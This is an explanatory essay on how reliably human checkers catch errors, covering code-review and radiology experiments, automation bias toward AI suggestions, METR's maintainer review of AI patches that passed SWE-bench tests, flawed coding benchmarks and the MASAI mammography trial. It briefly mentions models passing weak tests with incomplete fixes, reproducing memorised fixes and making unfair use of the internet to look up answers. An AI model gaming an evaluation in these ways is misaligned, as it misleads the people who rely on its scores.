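An auditor's confidence is a poor guide to which reviews to trust. Moeckel and Plumlee found that auditors were generally as confident in inaccurate or incomplete memories as in accurate ones.

### Programmers reviewing unfamiliar code

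Spadini, Palomba and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Driven Code Review*, asked 92 programmers, most of whom programmed every day, to review changes to JPacman, a small open-source project that none of them knew. One change contained four bugs and two maintainability problems, and the other five bugs and three maintainability problems. The bugs included a copy-and-paste mistake and a wrong boundary, like the `>` in the late-fee function. A comment counted only if it was in the right place and correctly identified the problem.

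The researchers also varied which code the programmers saw and in what order. One group began with the tests, the code that checks whether the rest of the program works. Another began with the main code, and a third saw only the main code.

| | Tests first | Main code first | Main code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found in the main code | 28% | 33% | 28% |
| Maintainability problems found in the main code | 8% | 21% | 18% |
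| Bugs found in the tests | 40% | 17% | Not shown |
| Maintainability problems found in the tests | 18% | 13% | Not shown |
| Average time | 7 min 11 s | 6 min 27 s | 5 min 29 s |

Programmers who saw the tests before the main code found more than twice as many of the bugs in the tests, but fewer than half as many of the maintainability problems in the main code. The differences in bugs found in the main code were not significant. Changing the order seems to have shifted the reviewers' attention from the main code to the tests without making them better overall.

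The results also help explain why review records contain so many maintainability problems, such as unclear names and duplicated code. These programmers found a smaller share of the maintainability problems in the main code than of the bugs there, which suggests that the records don't reflect a special skill at spotting such problems. Maintainability problems may dominate the records because code contains so many of them, whereas programmers have already removed many bugs by testing. This explanation is tentative, because the researchers planted few maintainability problems, and how many of them reviewers found depended heavily on which change they reviewed.

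Five to seven minutes with unfamiliar code is not much like a review at work. A colleague who had written part of the program might have found more. But Spadini and colleagues also made errors more common than in real code so that they would need fewer participants. A reviewer who finds a bug in the first few lines may have more reason to keep looking than one whose last ten reviews turned up nothing.

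### Radiologists looking for something else

In the best-known radiology experiment with a planted object, Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer, in five sets of CT images. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it. Brady adds that these radiologists spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained the gorilla, and that eye tracking showed 12 of them looking straight at it.

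Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while concentrating on another task. The gorilla result is weak evidence about medical errors, because a real lung scan would never show a gorilla and the radiologists' job was to find nodules.

Williams, Carrigan and colleagues had 50 radiologists search seven chest CTs for lung nodules. The last scan also showed two abnormalities that a radiologist ought to report, a breast mass 9.1 cm across and swollen lymph nodes. Of the radiologists, 66% missed the mass and 30% missed the lymph nodes. More experienced radiologists were no better at noticing them.

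In a second experiment, another 30 radiologists searched for a broader range of abnormalities. In this group, 97% caught the mass, up from 34% in the first experiment, and 90% caught the lymph nodes. The comparison is a little unfair to the first group, because the second had a list of possible findings that included a breast mass (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024, *Inattentional blindness in medicine*). But it shows that a catch rate depends on the task as well as the checker's skill. A manager who asks staff to verify the totals in a report should expect them to find wrong totals, but they may miss most other errors.

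Equipment can also narrow a person's attention. Hults and colleagues describe an experiment in which surgeons and trainees steered a small camera through a model of a patient's head. Some had a normal display, and others had an augmented one that outlined important structures such as arteries. The outlines helped people steer more accurately, but only one of the 15 who had them noticed a stray screw or a displaced optic nerve, compared with 12 of the 17 who had the normal display.

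The outlines may have mattered less than the extra work of managing them. In another study, 73 surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation without steering anything, and similar overlays made no difference to what they noticed. Some also had to count the movements of two instruments, and only 8% of them noticed a swab left at the edge of the picture, compared with 47% of those who simply watched.

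### When the planted error is the AI's suggestion

An AI system can also lead a checker to the wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

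| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to resist it, but even they got more than half of those cases wrong. The figures don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms without a suggestion.

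In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT. The first time, they had no AI result. The other three times, they saw results that the researchers had prepared, 12 of which were wrong. In four of these, the supposed AI missed a patient who needed the CT, and in eight it raised a false alarm.

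| Condition | Needed CTs the radiologists missed | Unneeded CTs they recommended |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result, to be kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result, to be deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file, with suspicious areas outlined | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists caught about 97% of these cases when working alone, but between 67% and 79% after seeing a wrong result from the AI. They did somewhat better when they believed that nobody would keep the AI's answer on file, or when the program outlined the area it flagged as suspicious. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only four missed cases for each radiologist. But the wrong results led to both more missed cases and more false alarms, which is hard to explain by a general tendency to recommend more or fewer scans.

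More recent experiments have used text from language models. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited. The study had no group that wrote its own replies, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the doctors would have made unaided.

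Training in the use of AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases, along with advice from ChatGPT, to 44 doctors who had already taken a course on AI. Half received advice with planted errors in three of the cases, and they scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning. The others, whose advice had no planted errors, scored 84.9%.

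These experiments don't show that doctors do worse with AI overall. Suppose a radiologist answers correctly in 80% of the cases where the AI is right and 20% of the cases where it is wrong, roughly as the least experienced group did in Dratsch and colleagues' study. If the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, as it was in that study, the radiologist will be right 62% of the time. If the AI is wrong in only 5% of cases, the radiologist will be right 77% of the time, which may well be better than they could do alone. But the radiologist is an equally weak check on the AI in both situations, correcting only one in five of its mistakes.

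Even this may be too optimistic for a very reliable system. People have a reason to stay suspicious when they see a wrong suggestion every few minutes, but they may stop checking if they see only one a month. The Stanford field study of accountants suggests that even a warning from the system may not be enough to keep them checking.

### Planted errors and natural ones

People missed half or more of the planted errors in most of these experiments. So a company that has a person approve all of a model's output can't assume that the person will catch most of the mistakes. It needs evidence of how well its own check works, which it could get by planting errors.

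Some researchers object to the method itself. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, argued in a response published by Times Higher Education that artificial studies strip peer review of its social context and tend to confirm what their designers already believed. A reviewer at work can ask a colleague, look up what went wrong last time, and expect trouble if a serious mistake gets through, but the programmers who reviewed JPacman had none of this. The objection is weaker against the BMJ experiment, where some reviewers thought they were doing an ordinary review, and against the confirmation letters, which went to customers who could check their own records.

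Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, though in peer review natural errors don't seem any easier to find. An editorial summarised in NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites a study in which 260 readers looked at a clinical trial report with 39 discrepancies. The readers missed 95% of them, finding about two each on average, even though the researchers had told them to examine the tables and figures for discrepancies. As with the BMJ reviewers, some readers may have stopped once they had seen enough to distrust the paper.

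Two radiology studies looked at real breast cancers that were visible on CT scans taken for another reason. *Missed and Detected Incidental Breast Cancers on Contrast Enhanced Chest CT* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists at a Korean hospital had missed the cancer in 54 of 84 women (64%). *Identification of incidental breast cancers by radiologists* (Filippini and Wilkinson, 2021) audited the scans of older women in Oxford, where radiologists never reported 37% of the visible tumours and reported another 14% late.

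The Korean figure is almost the same as the 66% in Williams and colleagues' experiment, even though the real tumours averaged about 1 cm across and the planted mass, at 9.1 cm, should have been far easier to see. Radiologists in ordinary practice probably search more of the scan than those in the experiment, whose instructions mentioned only lung nodules. The Korean figure may also be too high, because Park and colleagues included only scans taken at least three months before the diagnosis, which probably excluded many women whose cancer the radiologist had reported promptly.

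Asking radiologists to look at the breast helped with real tumours too. When three chest radiologists reread the Korean scans with this instruction, they missed the cancer in 6, 8 and 17 of the women respectively. But they knew most of these women had cancer, so they would probably miss more cancers in routine work.

Some errors are very hard to plant, which is a more serious limitation when asking what people add to model evaluations. An experimenter can easily change the $4,800 on the cleaning invoice to $8,400, or remove the bill for the windows. But to plant the unrecorded discount, the experimenter would have to recruit the office manager, stage the phone call and wait to see whether anyone mentioned it. Researchers nearly always plant errors that a checker can find in the documents or images provided, and a test designer could write a grading criterion for most of these. The low catch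 rates are therefore good evidence that people are unreliable at the kind of checking a program might take over, but much weaker evidence about the errors people catch because of something they heard at work.

A catch rate also doesn't show how many of the errors would have been missed without the BMJ's reviewers, since an editor might have found the same ones. Smith complained in 1997 that nobody had compared peer review with publishing what the editors chose and letting readers argue about it afterwards.

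## AI work judged by automated tests and by the people who must accept it

Planted errors show how well a checker finds faults, but to learn what a model evaluation misses, researchers can give AI work that has passed a test to the people who would have to accept it. If those people reject the work for a good reason, the test has missed an error. The best evidence comes from software, because coding tests use tasks from real projects, and many of those projects' maintainers are still active.

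For about a year and a half, the usual test of this kind was SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024. It contains 500 problems reported in 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the project's own fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). An automated grader then runs two sets of tests, as Epoch AI describes, and no person reads the patch. The first set failed before the project's fix and passed afterwards, so it shows whether the patch solves the problem. The second passed both before and after the fix, and is there to show whether the patch breaks something else.

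### Maintainers review patches that passed the tests

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in March 2026 in which four maintainers reviewed patches. Two were from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one from pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for problems in the benchmark, and 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had previously merged. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch, though they may have recognised some of the human ones. For each patch, the maintainers decided whether to merge it or request changes, and gave their main reason.

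The AI patches included 265 that had passed the automated grader and 31 that had failed it. METR assumed that the maintainers would reject any patch that failed, and used those 31 to check this assumption.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though their own projects had merged every one of them. It would be unfair to hold a model to a standard that accepted human work often fails, so METR divided each model's result by this figure:

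adjusted score = share of problems with a patch the maintainers would merge ÷ 0.68

A model therefore scores 50% if the maintainers would merge its patches for 34% of the problems. The automated grader's scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches passed the grader.

On average, the maintainers' adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points lower than the grader's. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The grader passed about 56 of every 100 AI attempts, while the maintainers would have merged about 21, or about 31 after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that the grader passes.

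The size of the gap is less certain than these decimals suggest. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't account for this. The adjusted gap would be about 17 points if the rate were 54% and about 30 if it were 80%. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept a bad patch by mistake.

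The 68% may partly reflect standards that have changed since the projects merged these patches, but maintainers also seem to disagree about the last details. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. Experienced radiologists are inconsistent too, and had major disagreements with 32% of their own earlier reports in the study that Brady cites.

Fussiness about details does not explain the gap, however. When METR also counted patches that the maintainer thought were more than 80% of the way there, the models still scored only about half as high as they did under the automated grader.

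### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

| Reason | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Code quality | The code was long-winded or ignored the project's standards |
| Breaks other code | The patch caused failures in an unrelated part of the program |
| Core functionality | The patch did not solve the reported problem, or had bugs |

Rejections for code quality are to be expected, given that about three-quarters of the findings in the review records did not affect the program's visible behavior. The other two reasons for rejection are more damaging to the benchmark, because its tests are meant to detect those faults.

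The reasons also changed from model to model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. Many attempts that would once have failed the tests now passed them but fell short on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where OpenAI's GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

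METR converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a person needs to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon according to the tests | Time horizon according to the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
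| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length. METR is confident only that the tests greatly overstate the time horizon.

The gap also varied by project: 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Pytest may have stricter standards or problems with weaker tests, but it had only one reviewer, who may have been harder to please.

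### What the gap does not measure

METR cautions that the models had one attempt at each problem, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. It also thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. A maintainer who rejects a patch because it duplicates an existing function may need one sentence to explain the problem, and the model may correct it in a minute.

The reviews also differed from ordinary ones because the maintainers could not run their projects' usual automated checks, as METR had put each patch into an old copy of the code. They knew that the patches had passed some tests, but had no program to point out style mistakes. Gunawardena and colleagues found that simple tools could have raised 38% of the concerns in the code reviews they sampled. Some of the faults that led maintainers to reject patches would therefore not have needed a human reviewer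 in a real project, because a program would have flagged them first. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made it easier for AI patches to be accepted.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, and several generations have followed it. The evidence on whether the gap is growing or shrinking is weak. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the grader's.

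### Tests that reject correct work

Automated tests can also fail good work. The 31 patches that failed the grader covered 27 problems, and METR's maintainers found only one problem (3.7%) where the grader had rejected a valid patch. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because METR did not choose the patches at random and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of almost one in five.

Shortly before, OpenAI had given up on the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It audited 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently. Useful Machines reports that 59.4% of them had material faults in the tests or the description. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’* (2026), the tests for 35.5% of the problems relied on specific function names that were unavailable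 to the model, and those for 18.8% checked unrelated features.

Hidden tests can fail correct code because of a function's name. For example, a model reads that customers who are exactly 30 days late are charged no late fee, and writes a new function, `late_fee`, that charges them correctly. But the programmer who originally fixed the problem named the function `overdue_charge`, and the hidden tests use that name, so the model fails. A maintainer would at most have asked the model to rename the function.

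METR's 3.7% and OpenAI's 59.4% don't conflict, because they measure different things. METR's maintainers reviewed particular patches, most of which were wrong whether or not the tests were fair. OpenAI looked for unfair tests among the problems that a strong model kept failing, where such tests are most likely to be found. As models improve, faulty tests account for a growing share of their remaining failures. For example, if 50 of the 500 problems have tests that reject correct work, those 50 make up a sixth of the failures of a weak model that fails 300 problems, but more than 60% of the failures of a strong model that fails 80.

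The audit still implies that the benchmark is worse than many people had assumed. OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it sampled, or about 82 problems. Even if every other problem was sound, 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. In 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

OpenAI also found that models could reproduce the original fixes exactly, presumably because they had seen them in training. A maintainer would have no reason to object to such a patch, since the project chose that fix. But this recall makes the score a poor guide to how the model will do on a problem nobody has solved yet.

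OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but then had to retract the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Experienced software engineers, five to a task, reviewed the same tasks and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

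Some of these tests were too strict, and others were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers noticed more of the weak tests than the agents did. They chose weak tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so for 4.1%.

Models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Either the tests were too weak to detect its mistakes, or it guessed or had memorized details missing from the task description.

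OpenAI's explanation is that the original problem reports and patches came out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. Programmers often write a test to check one specific change after everyone involved has agreed on what the change should do. The test worked in that setting because people supplied whatever it left out. Without those exchanges, the same test can be too strict about names and too lenient about everything the discussion had settled.

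### Writing the maintainer's standard into the test

A test designer can try to add what the reviewers care about. Senior SWE-Bench, another coding benchmark, reports two scores. The basic score leaves out design. The "tasteful" score also includes a judge's assessment of taste and the design preferences written into the criteria for each task. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives the results for July:

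| Model | Basic score | Tasteful score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

A company that chose a model by its basic score would have picked GPT-5.5, the model whose working code most often needed a reviewer to send it back.

The most ambitious attempt so far is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each. For each task, the maintainer listed the criteria a patch must meet to be merged (blockers) and others whose failure would only count against it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

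The grader combines several kinds of check:

| Question | How the grader answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | It runs tests, and on complex tasks an AI model first adapts them to the names the patch uses |
| Do the model's own tests work? | It runs them on the old, faulty code, where they have to fail |
| Does the patch change only what it should? | It compares the patch with limits on files and lines changed |
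| Is the code well designed and in keeping with the project? | An AI model reads the patch with the maintainer's written criterion |

The first of these deals with the `overdue_charge` problem. The last is meant to capture faults that no test would reveal. In one task, the model has to write a helper called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a C++ program. For warnings of more than one line, the maintainer wants this:

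```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote this instead:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, because `LOG_WARNING` currently writes to `std::cerr`, the standard channel for errors. But if a programmer later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the second version will put half of each warning in the file and half on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker. Automated tests usually miss this kind of error, which makes later work harder, but here an evaluation catches it.

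Each task's author also tested the criteria by writing a deliberately bad solution designed to pass and a good but unusual one that might be wrongly rejected. By Cognition's own analysis, FrontierCode accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro. Models can also cheat by looking up the answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that this version gives zero to runs that made unfair use of the internet.

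Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, raised the standard. The new version draws on 55% more projects, has 43% more blockers and requires larger changes. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning requirements that nobody states but that a good programmer would infer. If the report describes a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a similar part, the model should fix both. Scores fell for every model that Cognition listed, but by very different amounts:

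| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, as Franzen reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1%, though at a medium effort setting. Fable 5.2 scored lower at its maximum setting, which cost an average of $44.70 per task, than at a cheaper one.

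A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for minor faults, so the share of patches that clear every blocker must be at least as high as the 49.1% score. The score is therefore not a measure of how many patches maintainers would merge. The figures also aren't comparable with METR's, because the FrontierCode tasks are much harder.

### How far an evaluation can take over the reviewer's judgement

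FrontierCode shows that much of what reviewers know can go into a test. Given enough time, maintainers can write down project conventions, a preference for existing functions and worries about future changes. But at 40 hours each, the first 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours of work by people who knew the projects well.

It is harder to know whether the criteria match what maintainers would decide. The direct way to find out is to use METR's method and have maintainers review the patches that cleared every blocker, without telling them where the patches came from. If maintainers accepted these patches at about the same rate as good human patches, the criteria would have captured most of their standard. New reasons for rejection would suggest that the criteria miss something maintainers notice only when they see the code.

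A result from AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, suggests that the work that meets the most requirements is not always the work a judge prefers as a whole. The test scores models both on written requirements and in head-to-head comparisons. According to Franzen, Fable 5.2 met the requirements more often than Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 ranked higher in the comparisons, by 1,800 points to 1,785. That difference is small, and comparisons may reward polish as well as substance.

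In some respects, the benchmark is stricter than the human review it is modeled on. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally merged. Cognition says its human and AI audits frequently found subtle edge cases in the original code. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole that the project had merged, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers. Some of the differences are clearly due to reviewers' mistakes, though not all are. This fits the experiments with planted errors, in which programmers missed most of the bugs.

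Even if a benchmark copied the maintainer's standard perfectly, the reviewer would still have work to do. FrontierCode's criteria apply to tasks that somebody has already studied for a week, but nobody has written the blockers for a model's new patch. A project can use a benchmark score to estimate roughly how often the model's patches will need correcting, but a person or another AI model has to check each patch to find out which ones do.

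### When errors carry over into the next month

Coding benchmarks treat each patch as a separate job, but in bookkeeping, each year's accounts start from the previous year's, and a mistake that nobody corrects stays in the books. Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers in New York, designed AccountingBench to show this. According to Public Accountant, the strongest models began within 1% of the human accountants' balances but were more than 15% off later in the year, as errors accumulated.

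The 15% figure doesn't indicate how today's models perform, but the design shows how much even a mediocre check can achieve. If a model adds an error of 1.3% of the balance each month, always in the same direction, the balance is 15.6% off after twelve months without correction. If a reviewer removes 60% of the accumulated error at each month-end, the error left after each review never reaches 0.9%, because the reviewer gets another chance at the old mistakes every month.

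Some real mistakes cancel each other out, and others become harder to find over time. If a model books warehouse cleaning to head office in January and nobody objects, the same mistake in February will look normal. By the following year, anyone comparing the two periods will see two wrong figures that agree. A monthly reviewer who misses the error the first time may be less likely to catch it the second time.

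Newer tests, including APEX-Accounting, mostly start each task afresh. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* ranks Claude Fable 5 first, followed closely by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which met 52.6% of the criteria, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which met 51.5%. Even the best models rarely succeeded consistently, which would matter more in a test that ran for a year, because errors in one month would carry over into the next.

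In FinBalance, models must turn source documents into entries and then into a balance sheet, which lists what a company owns and owes. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* reports that leading models often produced plausible entries, but their balance sheets didn't match those entries. This is a serious fault, but it doesn't take a person to catch it, because an ordinary accounting program adds up entries without mistakes and would have revealed the mismatch at once.

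Some tasks, though, depend on facts that somebody has to find out. A firm preparing a VAT return, the regular statement of the sales tax it owes, may want to reclaim the tax on a new van. Its right to do so may depend on whether the owner also drives the van at weekends, and an experienced bookkeeper knows to ask. If a test designer supplies the answer in a note, as with the discount on the cleaning invoice, the model doesn't need to ask. Giving the model a simulated owner to question would be a fairer test of whether it thinks of asking, but the designer would still have to anticipate the question to write the owner's answer.

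### Journalists grade AI answers about the news

In news, journalists are the nearest equivalent of maintainers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC (2025) had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists judged whether each answer was accurate, had proper sources, separated opinion from fact and gave enough context. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious problems in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

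A test with a fixed answer would have missed many of the sourcing problems. An assistant may correctly name the winner of an election but cite an article that never mentions the result. That answer would pass the test, but a journalist who opens the article will notice the bad citation. Some accuracy errors also arise because an answer that was correct when the model finished its training is wrong by the time somebody asks.

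These figures should be read with some caution. The assistants have changed since 2025, and the broadcasters compete with them for readers, so they have an interest in showing that the assistants are unreliable. Unlike METR's maintainers, the journalists knew they were grading AI, and they graded no human-written answers that would show how strict they were. If they would have rejected a third of their colleagues' work too, as the maintainers did, the 45% would overstate how much worse the assistants are than human journalists.

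The 45% for AI answers is not directly comparable with the 48% of American newspaper stories in which Maier's sources found a factual error. The newspaper stories had already been through at least two editors, while the AI answers went to the user unedited. Maier's sources also counted misspellings and wrong job titles, not just serious mistakes. To find out how much an editor would improve the AI answers, some of the journalists would have to correct them before others graded them.

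## What happens when a human checker is removed

Audit files and experiments with planted errors don't show whether another check would have found the same error. The most direct way to measure how many errors only a particular checker catches is to remove that checker from some of the work, keep everything else the same, and count the errors that reach the user. This count also reflects any change in how carefully everyone else works.

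Measuring the effect of removing a checker requires someone else to count the errors. If a firm stops reviewing its journal entries, the number of recorded errors will fall because the reviewer was recording them. The firm also needs similar work that is still checked for comparison, since error rates change for many other reasons. Breast screening can meet both conditions. Within a couple of years, doctors diagnose many of the cancers that screening missed, and a screening programme can randomly assign women to different methods.

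### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) did this within Sweden's national screening programme. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the method. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer, and the score determined what happened next:

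| AI score | Radiologists who read the images | AI marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | No |
| 8 or 9 | One | Yes |
| 10 | Two | Yes |

The radiologists could see the score while they read, but the researchers asked them to turn on the marks only at the end.

The system gave a score of 10 to 7.2% of the examinations, and software failures left another 0.7% without a score. The trial therefore removed the second reading for about 92% of the women in the AI group, but kept the first reading for all of them. The single reader could still refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists reviewed it and decided together. Radiologists used these meetings for 3.8% of the women in the AI group and 3.7% in the control group.

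Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results, including the interval cancers:

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
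| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. This is strong evidence against the idea that removing a human reader lets more cancers through, at least in this workflow.

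### Why the trial needed two years and 100,000 women

On the day of the screening, a missed cancer looks the same as a healthy result. The 338 cancers found in the AI group don't show whether a second reader would have caught others. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, and counting them took at least two years of follow-up. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science in *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is also a very good stand-in for deaths from breast cancer, which would take much longer to measure.

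MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it tested whether the new method was not much worse than the old one. This design suits a method that saves a lot of work, since a health service may adopt it even if it finds no more cancers. The researchers decided in advance to accept at most a 20% increase in interval cancers. Because interval cancers are rare, they needed about 100,000 women to rule out a larger increase.

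The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The method passed because 18% is below the 20% limit. The claim of "Fewer missed cancer cases" in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is too strong, because a difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

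Interval cancers are also an imprecise measure of missed errors, since many of them were not visible at the screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%). If the same share applied in Sweden, about 29 of the control group's 93 interval cancers would have been visible. An 18% increase would add about 17 interval cancers, and if all of these were visible, the number of visible cancers that radiologists missed would rise by more than half, from about 29 to 46. This is the worst case, and the best estimate is that interval cancers fell, but MASAI still rules out harm less firmly than its size suggests.

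The improvement in sensitivity may also overstate the benefit to women. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all known cancers, or 338 ÷ (338 + 82) for the AI group. The AI group had 420 known cancers and the control group had 355, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours. Some of the difference may be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers are probably tumours that radiologists would otherwise have found at the next screening. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping the woman.

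The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring on this point. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, meaning they had grown into the surrounding tissue. The AI group had no more of the low-grade, non-invasive cancers that are least likely to cause harm. Lång told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team also plans to study the next screening round. If the AI mostly found cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers in that round.

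### What the missing reader would have added

MASAI removed one radiologist and gave the other an AI system, so its result combines the effects of both changes. In a hypothetical example, two radiologists find 100 cancers, one alone finds 90, and one with AI finds 129. Replacing the second radiologist with AI then increases the total by 29, even though the second radiologist had been adding ten. Two radiologists with AI might find 133, so the second would still add four. The trial compared the equivalent of 129 with 100, which is the comparison a health service needs when choosing between the two methods. To measure what only the second radiologist catches, researchers would need to compare one radiologist with two while keeping the AI the same.

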